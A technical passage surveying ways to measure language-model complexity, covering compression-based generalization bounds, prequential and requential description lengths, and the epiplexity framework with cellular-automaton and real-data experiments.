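| Quantization gap | 0.1 | 0.1 (assumed unchanged) | 0 (assumed) |
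| Bound on the gap | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

(The value of 0.1 for Σ comes from the original example and is too low by the Pythia fit, which never goes below 0.27. Using 0.4 would add about 0.1 nats at 20 tokens per parameter and almost nothing at 1,000.)

The file is 3 bits per parameter in both cases. The bound drops from 1.8 nats to 0.2 only because the same file size is divided by 50 times as many tokens, not because the model is simpler.

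The quantization gap may grow rather than stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fits a law in which the damage from quantization grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks exponentially as bits are added.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) finds that, in Pythia checkpoints, the loss gap between the quantized and original models grows as D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens. At that rate, 50 times more tokens would multiply the gap by eight, from 0.1 nats to 0.8, and undo much of the gain. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that the additional tokens cause this growth. It reports that a model with 160 million parameters had about the same 4-bit error after 12 billion tokens as after 100 billion, provided that each run ended with the usual learning-rate decay.

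A developer can avoid the dispute by storing the model at 8 bits. The file becomes 2.7 times as large, but if rounding to 8 bits doesn't degrade the model, the bound is still about 0.2 nats. With this much data, a more complex description of the model gives as good a guarantee as a simpler one.

### Bounds from requential codes

A better test of simplicity holds the data fixed and changes only the model, which requires a code whose length doesn't automatically grow with the parameter count. Qiu and colleagues introduced such a code, called requential coding, in July 2026. It records only which of the model's own samples a teacher model picked for it to train on. They used the length of this code in the bound from Finzi and colleagues, again with a failure probability of 1 percent.

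Their bound improved as models grew, on both web text and images. The data was fixed at 2 billion tokens, so more data can't explain the improvement. On OpenWebText, split into single characters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The bound depends on both training loss, which fell, and code length, so the drop shows that the larger models fit better without a matching rise in complexity. It doesn't by itself show that their complexity fell.

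Qiu and colleagues also trained models with 20 tokens per parameter, and for these the certified gap on OpenWebText fell to 0.26 nats per character at 247 million parameters. This isn't comparable with the 1.8 nats in the earlier example, because a character is a much smaller unit than a token and the vocabulary had only 96 symbols, so random guessing gives a loss of 4.6 nats.

On FineWeb, a collection of web text that Qiu and colleagues split into ordinary tokens, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter. With 20 tokens per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,257 and Σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats per token at 1 bit and about 2.1 at the 4 bits of the quantized baseline. Qiu and colleagues also assumed, in the baseline's favor, that quantization does no damage, and their bound was still tighter.

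With the smallest models excluded, the code length per parameter also fell as a power law in model size. If this trend continues, C goes to zero and the certified gap vanishes, even at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. This is the strongest evidence for the view, since the quantization bounds could not show this, but it rests on a fit to five models, the largest with about a billion parameters.

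Nobody could send a model this way in practice, because the time needed to produce the message grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. The guarantee still holds, since it requires only that a code of that length exists. The reported lengths are averages, but Qiu and colleagues estimate that for a 100-million-parameter model, the length of a particular message differs from the average by less than 1 percent.

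### What the guarantees cover

Moving from documents to tokens made the bounds much tighter but changed what they cover. A document-level bound covers new documents from the same source, while a token-level bound covers the average of the eᵢ, the loss on a fresh next token after a context that was in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues state that the token-level bound does not extend to different contexts, and the bounds of Finzi and of Qiu have the same restriction. In a new document, almost every context longer than a few words is new to the model.

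How much this matters depends on how many next tokens are plausible. After "The capital of France is", a fresh draw nearly always gives the same word as the original, so predicting it requires no generalization. At the start of a sentence, thousands of continuations are possible. Lotfi's group measured the spread of LLaMA2-7B's predictions on training contexts and found it high at many positions, so a model that had only memorized the continuations would do badly on fresh ones. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9 percent with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only four models and nearly everything improves with size.

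For some uses, the training contexts are the ones that matter. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known sequence and use a model to decide which amino acids to change. Lotfi's group obtained a bound of 1.62 bits for a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) handles dependence between tokens differently. It compares the loss on the training set with the loss on an independent copy of the whole set, so the bound also covers new contexts. It replaces the compressed size with the mutual information between the training data and the learned model. The bound assumes that the influence of earlier text fades at a known rate, and it includes a penalty whose main factor grows in proportion to 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the number of preceding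 tokens the model uses. For a window of 1,000 tokens that factor is about 2,000, so the bound would be much looser than the others discussed here unless the mutual information were extremely small.

All of the compression bounds also apply to a modified copy of the model. Than and Phan (2025) object in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that nothing controls how the copy relates to the original, so a tight bound for one may be uninformative about the other. The quantization gap in Finzi and colleagues' bound is a difference in training loss, so it doesn't show how much the two models differ on new text.

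Lotfi's group trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that followed simple rules and on random sequences, then quantized the models more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences much sooner than the rule-based ones. A coarsely quantized copy of a model may therefore have lost memorized material that the original still holds, so a guarantee for the copy can't rule out memorization in the original.

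Smoothing changes the model as well. The best α in the bound of Finzi and colleagues is about C/(1 + C), which is 0.1 in their worked example. The certified model would therefore replace one token in ten with a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and no one would deploy that. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the share falls to about one in 450. Quantization is less of an objection in practice because developers often deploy quantized models. With requential coding, the guarantee applies to the student, which learned from the teacher's choices, and not to the teacher, which trained on the real data.

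Each bound compares the training data with more data from the same source, so none covers new kinds of text. A model can have a strong guarantee and still fail completely on a programming language invented next year. The bounds also cover only next-token loss, not other measures such as whether a long answer is correct. Finzi and colleagues list the extension from single tokens to whole sequences and the quality of generated text among their open questions.

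### Guarantees without compression

A developer who only wants a guarantee can get one more easily from held-out documents. If nobody used those documents to choose the model, there is only one model to test on them, so the bound has no complexity term. With 100,000 held-out documents and a loss range of 15 nats, Hoeffding's inequality puts the population loss within about 0.06 nats of the held-out loss, at 95 percent confidence. This guarantee covers new documents and doesn't require quantizing the model, though the model's predictions still need a little smoothing to limit the loss range.

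One-pass training provides a similar guarantee without a held-out set. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) restates the classical argument, known as online-to-batch conversion. The loss on each fresh batch is an unbiased estimate of the current model's population loss, so a martingale inequality can use the average loss along the training curve to bound the average population loss of the successive models, with no compression term. The bound applies to the average over training, not specifically to the final model, and *One-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Two-layer Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a theorist still has to explain why the losses along the curve are low.

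The case for compression bounds must therefore be that they explain why the generalization gap is small, since a held-out test already shows that it is. A short code gives a reason the gap must be small, but the reason is incomplete. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from the training curve doesn't explain why complexity is low, and that they can't explain the curvature that makes large models easy to quantize.

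*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that in the overparameterized setting, where models have room to fit far more than their data, no bound computed from only the training set and the learned model can be tight for all learning algorithms and all data sources. This includes compression bounds with a fixed code. Such a bound could still be tight for transformers trained on human text, and training with 20 or more tokens per parameter is arguably outside the overparameterized setting.

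Compression becomes more useful where data are scarce. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. The problems are the data points, and there may be few of them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the pretrained model as given, so only the change made by the later training needs to go into the compressed file. They also handle the randomness of the model's answers, which the earlier bounds did not allow for, by drawing the random numbers separately, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model.

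The file still had to be tiny, but the bound doesn't depend on how the model was found. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a teacher without restrictions, then transferred its skill to a student whose update can have as few as one trainable number. The students were on average 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers and kept 84 to 97 percent of the teachers' accuracy. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above that of the model before this training, and within 6 to 11 percent of the students' measured accuracy. Testing on held-out problems would make the compression unnecessary, but would leave fewer problems for training.

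## The description-length view that complexity is the bits taken from data

PAC-Bayes theorists want a short code because it leads to a guarantee. On the description-length view, the length of the code matters in its own right, because it measures how much information the model took from its data. A language model starts as random numbers that a few lines of program can regenerate. Everything else in it came from training, so its complexity is the number of bits that passed from the data to the model. This definition doesn't involve parameters. It doesn't need a fixed dataset either, since one can keep a running total as data arrive, although the bits are hard to count.

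### Sending the weights

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978 with a two-part code, as Grünwald and Roos (2019) recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. The sender transmits the parameters θ and then the data encoded with their help:

$$L(\text{data}) \;=\; \min_\theta \big[\, L(\theta) - \log_2 p_\theta(\text{data}) \,\big]$$

Another decimal place of a parameter is worth sending only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens L(θ), the part of the message that describes the model.

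This approach fails badly for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, considered a receiver who already has the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and needs only their labels. Since there are ten classes, a sender can transmit the labels without a model in 166,000 bits. A network with a million parameters, stored at the usual 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many. The best published method for compressing an accurate network still needed more than 14 million bits. By this count the network explains the labels very poorly, even though it classifies 93 percent of new images correctly.

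The file is so long because it has an entry for every parameter, whether or not training stored any information there. Qiu and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a network with billions of parameters and only a few training examples. If the examples are 100 images with ten possible labels, someone who has the images needs at most 332 bits of labels to rebuild the network, while a file with even 1 bit per parameter takes billions of bits. Pruning doesn't shorten the file much, because the weights of such a network are typically not sparse.

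### Sending the data instead

Prequential coding avoids the problem by transmitting the training data and letting the receiver train the model. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid both published versions of it in 1984. In the usual explanation, a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, start with identical copies of an untrained model. They have agreed on the optimizer, the learning rate and the random seed, but only Alice has the text.

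Alice encodes the first batch using the untrained model's predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the length of the encoded batch is the model's total loss on it. Bob decodes the batch with his own copy of the model. Both then train on it in exactly the same way, so their copies stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next batch. At the end Bob has the whole dataset and the trained model, although Alice never sent any parameters. The total length of her message is the sum of the losses on each batch just before the model trained on it, which is the area under the one-pass loss curve.

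With this code, Blier and Ollivier transmitted the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, using a network with 93 percent test accuracy. For the labels of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. Both totals include the model. They also tried a variational code, which transmits each weight only as precisely as the data require. It needed 89,000 bits on CIFAR-10, even though training directly minimizes the length of that code.

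### The model's share of the message

The prequential message encodes the data as well as the model, so its length alone doesn't measure the model's complexity. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits needed to send the same data if Bob already had the trained model. They interpreted the remainder as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) developed this into a measure, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the loss curve and the loss at which it levels off.

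Suppose a model trains on five batches of 1,000 tokens each, and after training its loss is 4.0 nats per token on every batch.

| Batch | Loss on arrival (nats per token) | Cost on arrival (nats) | Cost with the finished model (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 500 |
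| 5 | 4.2 | 4,200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Total | | 29,700 | 20,000 | 9,700 |

The estimate for the model is 9,700 nats, or about 14,000 bits. If the model trained on five more batches at 4.0 nats per token and learned nothing from them, the message would grow by 20,000 nats and the estimate would stay the same. If the tokens were uniformly random, the loss would stay at about 10 nats per token throughout, so the message would take 50,000 nats and the estimate would be zero.

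Researchers disagree about which final loss to subtract. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the finished model's loss on its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use its loss on test data. The two losses are nearly equal in one-pass training, so the choice hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for a network that has memorized random labels over many passes. Such a network has zero training loss, so Yang and colleagues' measure attributes all the bits in the labels to the model. Donoway and colleagues' measure is near zero because it counts only what helps with new examples. It can even be negative if the finished model does worse on new data than it did along the way.

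### One upper bound minus another

The subtraction has a justification in algorithmic information theory. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. For a dataset X and a trained model h,

$$K(h) \;\approx\; K(X, h) - K(X \mid h)$$

up to small terms. Alice's message describes X and h together, so its length is an upper bound on K(X, h). The cost of the data under the finished model is an upper bound on K(X | h). As Finzi and colleagues point out in their paper on epiplexity, the difference between two upper bounds is not an upper bound on anything. In the toy run, suppose that some cleverer program could reproduce the data from the finished model in 12,000 nats instead of 20,000. All one could then conclude is that the model's complexity is at most 17,700 nats, and the estimate of 9,700 might be far too low.

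Such a program probably exists, at least in principle. The weights of a finished network, at full precision, depend in detail on the batches that produced them. With unlimited computing power, one could train on every possible dataset and keep those that produce exactly these weights. If very few do, the weights nearly determine the data and are about as complex as the whole dataset. Most of that complexity would be in trailing digits that have no effect on the predictions. So the estimate may be reasonable for the complexity of what the model does, even if it is poor for the complexity of the exact weights.

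Yang and colleagues recently proved a version of the estimate for classifiers. Let X be the training inputs and Y their labels. Let T(θ | X, Y) be the probability that training on those labels yields the parameters θ, and T(θ | X) the average of this probability over all the labels the source might have produced. They need one condition. The finished model must give the actual labels at least as much probability as an ideal observer would, who knew the training procedure but saw only the inputs and the finished weights. Bayes' rule gives the observer's probability as T(θ | X, Y) P(Y | X) / T(θ | X), where P is the true distribution of labels. Taking logarithms gives

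$$L_{\text{preq}} - L_{\text{final}} \;\ge\; \log\frac{T(\theta \mid X, Y)}{T(\theta \mid X)} \;+\; \log\frac{P(Y \mid X)}{Q_{\text{preq}}(Y \mid X)}$$

where Q_preq is the probability that the successive models gave to the labels as they arrived. The last term is never negative on average. The term before it is, on average, the length of a description of θ for a receiver who has the inputs and knows how training behaves. On average, then, the subtraction does give an upper bound on a well-defined description length.

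The condition fails if the model underfits, because the model then gives the actual labels too little probability. It also fails if the weights nearly identify the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network. A language model with a training loss of 2 or 3 nats per token is far from fitting its data closely. Yang and colleagues leave large-scale pretraining for future work.

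They tested the theory indirectly, on 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the result of the subtraction and the generalization gap. This is less striking than it looks, because the subtraction itself gives a kind of generalization gap, summed over training sets of increasing size. The prequential cost consists of losses on images that the network had not yet trained on, and the other term is a training loss.

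The estimate also tends to be large for language models. Finzi and colleagues computed it for the Pythia models in their work on compute-optimal models. Their fitted curve gives more than 15 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters. A quantized file takes only 4 bits per parameter, even though the code was meant to avoid the waste of storing weights.

### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues trace the length of prequential messages to two kinds of waste. Alice transmits the exact text, although a different sample from the same source would have trained an equally good model. She also sends extra bits at every step for the full distance between the model and the truth, although the model closes only a little of that distance each time. A regularity that takes a thousand batches to learn therefore lengthens the message for all thousand.

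Their requential code removes most of both. Bob's model, the student, trains on samples that it generates itself, and Alice only tells him which ones to use. She chooses them with the help of a second model, the teacher, which has usually trained on real data. Bob never receives the teacher. Each step goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob both have the current student and a shared random seed. From these they can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches, each drawn from the student's own distribution.
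2. Alice goes through the list and accepts one candidate. Her acceptance rule ensures that the accepted batch has the same statistics as a batch drawn from the teacher.
3. She sends the number of that candidate.
4. Bob regenerates the batch from its number. Both train their copies of the student on it and start again with a new list.

A simple acceptance rule is rejection sampling. If the teacher gives a candidate probability Q and the student gives it P, Alice accepts it with a probability proportional to Q/P, so she favors candidates that the teacher considers more likely than the student does. More efficient rules bring the average length of the message close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher,

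$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)\,\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence from Q to P is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q with a code designed for P, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message takes at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. With batches of half a million tokens, the terms after the first are negligible.

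Suppose the data are ten-bit strings in which the first bit is always 1 and the other nine are random. The untrained student assigns equal probability to all 1,024 strings. The teacher has learned the rule and assigns equal probability to the 512 strings that start with 1. The ratio Q/P is 2 wherever Q is not zero, so the divergence is 1 bit per string. A batch of 1,000 strings therefore takes about 1,000 bits, plus at most 25 for the remaining terms. The prequential code takes 10,000 bits for a batch of that size.

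Suppose the student learns the rule from this one batch. From then on its predictions match the teacher's, so the divergence is zero and Alice can accept the first candidate every time. Each further batch takes at most about 5 bits, however random the other nine digits are. In the prequential code each further batch takes 9,000 bits, because Alice still has to encode the random digits. After 100 batches the total is about 1,500 bits, compared with 901,000 bits for the prequential code.

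(Alice's search in the first step would cover something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Splitting the batch into smaller blocks makes it faster and the message longer.)

Qiu and colleagues measure the length of the code without doing the search. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary training run.

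### Choosing a teacher

The student learns nothing unless the teacher is ahead of it, but any disagreement between the two lengthens the message. By default, Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture, starting point and settings as the student, and train it on real data while the student trains. The two develop similarly and stay close.

They also found two ways to shorten the code without making the student worse. One is to average the teacher's weights over recent steps. Otherwise the student has to follow the teacher's random fluctuations, which uses bits and teaches it nothing useful. The other is to occasionally reset the teacher to the student's current state, then pause the student and train the teacher on real data until its loss is back to what it was before the reset. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were.

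The area above the final loss corresponds roughly to a requential code with a badly chosen teacher. If the finished model were the teacher from the first step, its divergence from the student at each step would be about equal to the gap between their losses on real data, and those gaps add up to the area. Finzi and colleagues note this connection in the epiplexity paper. Across several groups of datasets, they found that the area was typically several times the requential length, but the two usually ranked datasets within a group in the same order. They recommend the area for rough comparisons, especially when the loss curve of an expensive run already exists.

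### Measured code lengths

The main comparison used models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were OpenWebText split into characters, small grayscale images split into pixels, and FineWeb split into ordinary tokens. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. The prequential message was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit parameters, so it is useless for compressing models. The area estimate was much shorter than the prequential message but still well above the length of the requential one.

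The requential code also beat the idealized 4-bit quantized file on all three datasets, by a wide margin on characters and images and a narrower one on FineWeb.

Compute-optimal models trained on FineWeb take about 1 bit per parameter from their data. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters takes around a billion bits (125 megabytes) from 20 billion tokens, or about one bit for every 20 tokens.

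The most informative experiment holds performance fixed and varies model size. On OpenWebText and the images, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, each on 5 billion tokens of real data. On FineWeb, the largest model had a billion parameters. They took the smallest model's final loss as the target and measured how many bits each larger model had received when it reached that loss. The number of bits fell steadily as the parameter count rose about a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each example, so they need fewer messages from Alice to become equally good. They reach the target loss partway through training, and they take in more bits as their loss falls further.

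Ensembles gave the same result. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight 77-million-parameter models on FineWeb and averaged the predictions within each group. The models in a group trained on the same stream of accepted samples and differed only in their random starting points, so a single message was enough to rebuild the whole group. A group of eight has about 615 million parameters, and its quantized file is eight times as long as that of one member. Yet the group needed a shorter requential code than a single model did to reach that model's final loss, because the averaged predictions followed the teacher more closely.

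These results are hard to reconcile with any measure based on counting parameters. They also show why the choice of code matters, since a code based on quantization would have reversed the models' ranking.

### How much the number depends on the code

Code lengths depend substantially on how they are measured, whereas a physical quantity such as mass should not. Changing the teacher changes the requential length, even if the student ends up equally good. Prequential lengths depend on the training recipe. Blier and Ollivier trained the same type of image network with and without data augmentation and batch normalization (a way of rescaling signals inside the network) and got clearly different lengths. Even with both, the network predicted better than guessing after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor predictions on the first few. The order of the data also matters, as Donoway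 and colleagues note, though for shuffled data it only adds noise.

The count also depends on the starting point. Alice and Bob share the architecture and the initial weights, so any knowledge those contain isn't counted. This is harmless for a randomly initialized network. Donoway and colleagues deliberately start from a pretrained model so that the total covers only what fine-tuning added.

The requential code describes the student, so a developer who wants to measure a model already trained on real text gets the code length of an imitation instead. Qiu and colleagues reply that quantization and pruning also describe an altered copy. They are right, but a quantized copy starts from the original's weights, whereas the student learns only from samples. Two models with the same average loss can still differ on rare material. A passage that the teacher has memorized but almost never generates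 will probably not reach the student, so the student's code length barely reflects it.

The most basic limitation is that any code length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. In the example with ten-bit strings, the student learned a single rule, "the first bit is 1", which takes a few words to state. The requential code took about 1,000 bits because the batch illustrated the rule 1,000 times. With batches of ten strings, and a student that still learned the rule in one step, the code would have taken about 22 bits. The code length also never goes down during training, so it still includes what the student learned early and has since forgotten.

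Nobody can close this gap by proving a matching lower bound. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string, a theorem that Finzi and colleagues discuss in the epiplexity paper. The limit is typically no more than a few thousand bits, while a language model's weights take up billions. So when a large model has a shorter code than a small one with the same loss, this proves only that the large model has a short description, and the small model may have one too.

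Decoding a requential message means rerunning the student's training, which takes more computation for a larger student. Qiu and colleagues suspect that part of the larger models' advantage comes from this extra computation. They suggest that a small model might compress further if a larger model helped to encode its training data.

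## The view that complexity depends on the learner's computing power

A requential message can be short because the model is simple, or because the receiver does a lot of computing to decode it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Finzi and colleagues included the amount of computing in their definition of complexity. Learning theorists usually take the training data as given and ask which model to choose. A developer with more text than compute has to choose which data to train on, and it helps to know how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from a dataset. Finzi and colleagues argue that classical measures of information can't measure this because they assume unlimited computing time.

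One of their examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short too, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. In classical information theory, a deterministic computation can't add information to its input, so by that standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

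### What unlimited time does to structure

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is very low for a million zeros and almost always high for a million coin tosses, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. A high value therefore indicates randomness rather than structure.

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is meant to measure only the structure in a string. The sophistication of a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set S that has x as a typical member. Typical means that someone who knows S can't describe x much more briefly than by giving its position in a list of S's members. For a string of coin tosses, S can be the set of all strings of the same length, which takes only a few words to describe. For a million zeros, S can contain just that string, which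 is also easy to describe. Both strings therefore have low sophistication, as intended.

Many things that seem full of structure may also have low sophistication, because there is no limit on how long the programs can run. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can produce them by going through every finite string and keeping the ones that pass. Similarly, a short program could find the best strategy in chess by searching every line of play, so with unlimited time the best strategy contains little information. Strings with high sophistication do exist, but Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular string is one of them.

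Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work. Sophistication normally splits the description of a string into a program and an input, and counts only the program, which must halt on every input. This requirement rules out a general interpreter that runs whatever code the input contains, because some code never halts. But with a time limit, one can add a timer to the interpreter so that it always halts. The same short interpreter then works for every string, so all strings have roughly the same tiny sophistication.

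### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues get around this by describing a source of data instead of a single string, and by requiring programs that can calculate probabilities. Let X be a random variable whose values are strings of n bits (in practice, a whole dataset). Let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that, within T(n) steps, can both draw a sample and give the probability of any string. The best of these programs is the one that gives the shortest total description,

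$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal P_T} \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Its two parts are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)\big]$$

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure that a learner with this time limit can find. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that learner. The interpreter with a timer can no longer serve as the model, because to give the probability of a string it would have to find all the inputs that produce that string, which generally takes far too long.

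Suppose there are three candidate programs for a dataset of a million bits.

| Program | Length (bits) | Data given the program (bits) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10⁶ |
| A catalog of common patterns | 5,000 | 900,000 | 10⁹ |
| Exact simulation of the source | 300 | 800,000 | 10¹⁵ |

With a limit of 10⁷ steps, only uniform guessing is possible and the epiplexity is 100 bits. At 10¹² steps the catalog gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity rises to 5,000 bits. At 10¹⁶ steps the simulation gives the shortest total, and the epiplexity drops to 300 bits. Raising the limit can never increase the total, because every program that was allowed before is still allowed, but it can increase or decrease the epiplexity.

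### Repeating patterns and pseudorandom output

A source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, each with probability one half, has small epiplexity and small time-bounded entropy, however long the string is. A short program can give both strings the right probability, and one more bit identifies which of them occurred.

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits. No test that runs in polynomial time can tell its output from true randomness, except with a negligible advantage ε(k). With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, the Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity is also at most about 256 bits, plus the length of the generator. But a learner without the seed can't make use of this. For learners limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

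$$n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k) \;<\; H_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; n + c, \qquad S_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; c + n\,\varepsilon(k)$$

where c is a constant. The output has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as possible and almost no epiplexity.

To see why, suppose some fast program P could compress the output. P can then serve as a test, which a string passes if P saves at least t bits on it, meaning P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output can pass with probability at most ε(k) higher, or the test would distinguish it from random. Summing over t from 1 to n limits the average saving to 1 + nε(k) bits, so the time-bounded entropy is close to n. Uniform guessing already describes everything in n + c bits, which leaves almost no room for a longer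 program.

The order of data can matter to a learner with limited computing power. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but if the product comes first, the primes are hard to predict. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders, but Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy can differ, assuming some permutations are easy to compute and hard to invert.

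The theoretical results are weaker for structure than for randomness. Under similar assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, but the logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The claim that real data contain far more structure than this therefore depends on measurements.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues searched among neural networks and measured the length of each with a requential code or, more roughly, from its loss curve. The time limit covers both rerunning the training and running the finished model on the dataset.

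Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after its starting state. For each rule, they estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens of final states.

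Rule 15 produces periodic behavior. The loss fell quickly to its minimum, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30 is chaotic. The loss didn't fall at all, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that are complex but partly predictable. The loss kept falling slowly, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity. In all three cases the starting state determines the final state, so the Shannon entropy of the answer is zero. The generating programs are also equally long and take the same amount of computing.

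In another experiment, they ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared two kinds of model. The ordinary model predicted the final state directly. The looped model wrote out the state after every four steps, and these extra tokens counted toward its code length and computing time. At low budgets the ordinary model gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with compute. Beyond a certain budget, the looped model gave the shorter one, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

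Finzi and colleagues think the looped model had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes little space to describe but many steps to carry out. The ordinary model couldn't do this and presumably learned a growing collection of shortcuts, such as recognizing gliders, which are small patterns that travel along the row, and predicting what happens when they collide. They infer this from the code lengths rather than from the inner workings of the networks. The result also depends on breaking the problem into small enough pieces, since models that wrote out only one, three or seven intermediate states had no advantage over direct prediction.

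A model can also need skills that the program generating its data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for what follows each symbol, then showed the model the table with some entries missing. The generating program only has to look up the probabilities, whereas the model has to look up the ones it can see and estimate the others from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the model saw all of it or none of it, because the model needed both skills only when part was missing. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no general limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data.

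### Text, chess and images

The comparison of real data used OpenWebText split into characters, chess games from the website Lichess, and small grayscale images split into pixels. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens, the models had up to 160 million parameters, and the time limit was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the text's total information.

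Qiu and colleagues later repeated part of this comparison with requential codes, again with 5 billion tokens per dataset, and added random strings and simple repeating strings as controls. By this measure, both controls had very little structure, images had a substantial amount and text had the most. Prequential codes, which also count randomness, gave similar values for random strings, images and text.

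The comparison is per token, but tokens differ between datasets. Five billion tokens make up fewer than 5 million images of 32 by 32 pixels, or about a billion words. Finzi and colleagues also used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, roughly the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Language again had the highest epiplexity. With unlimited compute, their formula gives about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. It gives about 14 billion for images converted into a 32-by-32 grid of learned codes, which leave out much of the fine detail. The result for images therefore depends heavily on how one represents them.

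These larger figures come from the area under a loss curve, which usually overestimates the code length. The formula also assumes that loss improves smoothly with compute, so it can't show a sudden drop like the one with rule 54.

### A relation between data and learner

On this view, the complexity of a dataset, or of the best model of it, is defined only relative to a learner with a given amount of compute. Finzi and colleagues associate the loss with time-bounded entropy, which is what the model couldn't predict. Epiplexity is what the model had to learn in order to predict the rest.

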